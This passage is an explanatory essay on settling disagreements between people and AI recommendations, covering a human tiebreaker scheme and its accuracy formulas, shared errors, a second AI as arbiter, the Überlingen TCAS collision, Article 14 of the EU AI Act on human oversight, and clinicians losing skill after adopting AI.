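People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. This protected them from 80% of the wrong advice but cost them 66% of the right advice. The tiebreaker had no earlier answer to defend and sided with a correct AI about twice as often. Since the AI was right in most disagreements, the scheme came out ahead by 35 cases in 1,000. (The published 4.45 points come from a statistical model, not from these rounded averages.)

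The tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong recommendations only 47% of the time, so the scheme catches fewer of the AI's mistakes than ordinary advice does. By these figures, it produces 78 more right answers than ordinary advice where the AI is right and 43 fewer where the AI is wrong. An organisation should therefore prefer ordinary advice if following a wrong recommendation is more than about 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

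A user who followed the AI at every disagreement would also have been right 210 times, so on average the scheme seems to have been about as accurate as the AI alone, although this varied between datasets.

The scheme also beat AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, and did about equally well in two. It lost the other three, all from a study of fake hotel reviews. Unaided people in that study were right 51.1% of the time and the AI 87%, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance.

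The main drawback is that this takes up the second person's time. The first person and the AI disagreed in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

### How accurate the people need to be

Berger and colleagues give a formula for the scheme's accuracy when everyone makes mistakes independently. If p_H is the accuracy of each person and p_A is the accuracy of the AI, the scheme is right with probability

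p_H p_A + p_H (1 − p_A) p_H + (1 − p_H) p_A p_H

In the first term, the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the tiebreaker supports the person. In the third, the first person is wrong, the AI is right, and the tiebreaker supports the AI.

The formula also shows when the scheme beats the AI alone. The two give different answers only when both people disagree with the AI. The scheme gains a right answer if the AI is wrong and both people are right, which has probability (1 − p_A) p_H². It loses one if the AI is right and both people are wrong, which has probability p_A (1 − p_H)². It therefore adds accuracy only if

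(1 − p_A) p_H² > p_A (1 − p_H)²

Dividing both sides by (1 − p_A)(1 − p_H)² gives

[p_H / (1 − p_H)]² > p_A / (1 − p_A)

The square of the people's odds of being right must exceed the AI's odds of being right. If the people are right 80% of the time, their odds are 4 to 1 and the square is 16, so the AI must be right less than about 94% of the time.

| Accuracy of each person | Their odds, squared | The scheme beats the AI alone if the AI's accuracy is below |
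|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.25 | 69% |
| 70% | 5.4 | 84% |
| 80% | 16 | 94% |
| 90% | 81 | 98.8% |

The AI in the worked example is just over the limit for users who are right 80% of the time. In 1,000 scans, two such users would correctly overrule it 32 times and wrongly overrule it 38 times, reducing the number of right answers from 950 to 944.

But a department that knew about the portable scanner could do much better by using that undercutting defeater to identify which cases need an arbiter. The AI is right on only 60 of the 100 portable scans, whereas the scheme would be right on about 83. If the department used the scheme for those scans and followed the AI on the rest, it would get about 973 right answers.

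If the two people differ in skill, their odds of being right multiply. A trainee who is right 70% of the time and a senior doctor who is right 95% of the time have combined odds of about 44 to 1, enough to improve on any AI that is right less than 97.8% of the time. It makes sense for the senior doctor to be the tiebreaker, because the tiebreaker sees only the disputed cases. In Berger and colleagues' data, when a top performer broke the ties, the weakest performers did 17 points better in the scheme than with AI advice, but about a point worse when another weak performer did.

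In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) add that a clinic can adjust how readily the AI marks a scan to avoid the worse kind of mistake. At one extreme, the AI marks every scan, and a patient gets the all-clear only if both people see nothing wrong.

The formula applies to yes-or-no questions. When there are many possible diagnoses, two doctors who independently name the same one are less likely to both be wrong, so their agreement is stronger evidence.

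### What shared mistakes change

Tiebreakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The two rates would be the same if their mistakes were independent of the AI's, so the gap suggests that cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too.

This lowers the limit. Suppose the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and each person is right on 800. If their mistakes are all independent, two people who agree would correctly overrule the AI 64 times and wrongly overrule it 36 times, a net gain of 28 correct answers. But suppose each person is right on only 50 of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, and on 750 of the 900 it gets right. If the two people are otherwise independent, they would correctly overrule the AI 25 times and wrongly overrule it 25 times, for no net gain. The limit for people who are right 80% of the time therefore drops from 94%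 to 90%.

Mistakes that the two people share also matter. If the second person always made the same mistakes as the first, they would take the same side in every disagreement with the AI, and the scheme would be only as accurate as one person.

The companion paper tested the scheme on six datasets, some from the same fields. On all six, the scheme was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone. Berger and colleagues found that people and AI systems agreed more often than their accuracy would predict. When this overlap was taken into account, the formula favoured the AI alone on every dataset.

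*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) concludes from a formal analysis that a human-AI team can outperform both its members only when it settles their disagreements in favour of whichever one is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to do this by comparing how confident the person and the AI were. This method scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right on a further 8.9% of the questions that the AI got wrong, so choosing the right answer whenever either side had it would have scored about 78%.

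*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that language models' mistakes didn't reliably become less like people's when the models were instructed to correct for human errors, argue against the human view or use different information.

Showing people the AI's work may increase the overlap between their errors and the AI's. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), groups of three people answered questions by vote. Groups without AI help were right on about 36% of the questions that an AI model got wrong, while groups with AI help were right on 21% or 22%, depending on the kind of help. This wasn't a controlled experiment, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, but the result supports having the arbiter judge the case before seeing the AI's answer.

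### A second AI system as arbiter

A second AI system could settle a conflict in seconds and at any hour, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes, even if it comes from another company. Shi and colleagues measured how much mistakes overlap on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.60 between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and 0.41 between people and either model.

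The second system may still be the better arbiter if it is much more accurate than the people available. The table again uses the AI that is right on 950 of 1,000 scans. An 80% accurate user and the arbiter must both disagree with the AI to overrule it. In the table, the user's mistakes are independent of those of the AI and the arbiter. The overlap figures are only illustrative because Shi and colleagues measured them on other tasks.

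| Arbiter | AI's 50 mistakes that the arbiter gets right | AI's 950 right answers that the arbiter gets wrong | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always follow the AI) | – | – | 950 |
| Second person, 80% accurate, independent mistakes | 40 | 190 | 944 |
| Second AI, 95% accurate, overlap of 0.60 | 19 | 19 | 961 |
| Specialist, 95% accurate, overlap of 0.41 | 28 | 28 | 967 |

The second AI repeats 31 of the first AI's 50 mistakes but still improves the result, because it rarely agrees with a user who is wrong to override the first AI. The second person catches twice as many mistakes as the second AI but also disputes 190 correct answers. If the hospital can find a specialist as accurate as the AI, that specialist does best.

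These figures assume that the scan belongs to the right patient. If someone has misfiled it, only a person who has met the patient is likely to notice. A second AI system also can't satisfy people who want a human to be responsible for the decision.

### A fixed rule: the Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, when two are about to collide, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller working alone in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the passenger jet's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The passenger jet's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended. They collided near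 Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

In its 2004 report, the German accident investigation bureau found that the international rules on TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

There are reasons for this rule besides TCAS being more accurate than controllers. TCAS coordinates two crews, so each crew has to be able to predict what the other will do. Even a crew that weighs the evidence carefully before departing from its instruction may fly into the path of a crew that follows its own. Crews also have very little time to weigh evidence. At Überlingen, the planes collided 36 seconds after TCAS issued its instructions.

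The exception covers defeaters that a crew can recognise quickly, such as a warning that the plane is about to hit the ground. Seeing another aircraft out of the window isn't a good enough reason to disobey TCAS, because that aircraft may not be the one it has detected.

Most AI recommendations differ from those of TCAS. A radiologist doesn't have to coordinate a decision about a scan with someone in another hospital, and there is usually time to ask a colleague. Engineers also understand the limits of TCAS much better than those of a neural network. But a rule agreed in advance could help in emergencies. If no second doctor is available, for example, a hospital might order further tests whenever either the AI or the doctor suspects bleeding in the brain. This would lead to some unnecessary tests, but staff wouldn't lose time deciding whether to trust the AI or the doctor.

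### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring and in decisions about public benefits as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and stop the system. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" (quoted in Pozzi et al.).

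Article 14 gives overseers the power to override but doesn't specify when they should use it, a complaint Pozzi and colleagues make about such rules in general. A law could hardly list every defeater, but it could require evidence that overseers recognise the common ones. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as face-recognition cameras. Nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it, though the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. If each person confirms 20% of false matches and 80% of true ones, and they make mistakes independently, both will confirm only 4% of false matches but also only 64% of true ones. Missing more true matches to avoid false ones is sensible where a false match could seriously harm an innocent person.

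These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring and benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to systems that form part of products already covered by EU safety law.

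Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, doubts that human oversight policies work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 of these policies and found two main problems. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because a human appears to be in control, and they let agencies and developers shift the blame to front-line staff.

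The Dutch benefits case fits this criticism well. Toeslagen would have satisfied a rule that required only human review, even though its officials couldn't see why the model had selected an application.

Call workers in Allegheny County are a partial counterexample, since they often made the right decision despite a wrong score. People can provide some oversight if they have evidence that doesn't come from the system, as these workers did.

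Green's alternative would account for such differences. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification before the agency went ahead. A benefits office could, for instance, add known errors to a set of old cases and publish how many its staff caught and how many correct outputs they rejected. This would take longer than appointing an overseer, but it would show whether the overseer improved the decisions.

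### Loss of skill

Even a good arbiter may get worse by relying on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The doctors were all experienced, so the drop wasn't due to trainees failing to learn.

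The study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop, because the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also became busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period including those with AI, and tired doctors may miss more. Still, a drop of six percentage points is large enough to take seriously.

Lange hopes that experts will keep their skills if they weigh an AI system's output against their own evidence instead of simply accepting it. The Polish doctors carried out every examination themselves and decided what to do about each growth, so an active role may not be enough. Experts may also need regular practice without AI. The tiebreaking scheme would provide that practice, because the first person always judges the case unaided, but nobody has yet tested whether it preserves skill.

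A fairly small loss of skill can turn a useful arbiter into a harmful one. If people's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, their squared odds fall from 16 to 9, and the limit for the AI drops from 94% to 90%. With an AI that is right on 920 of 1,000 scans, the scheme raises the total to 934 before the loss but lowers it to about 908 afterwards. A hospital that tests its staff only while they are using the AI won't detect this loss.
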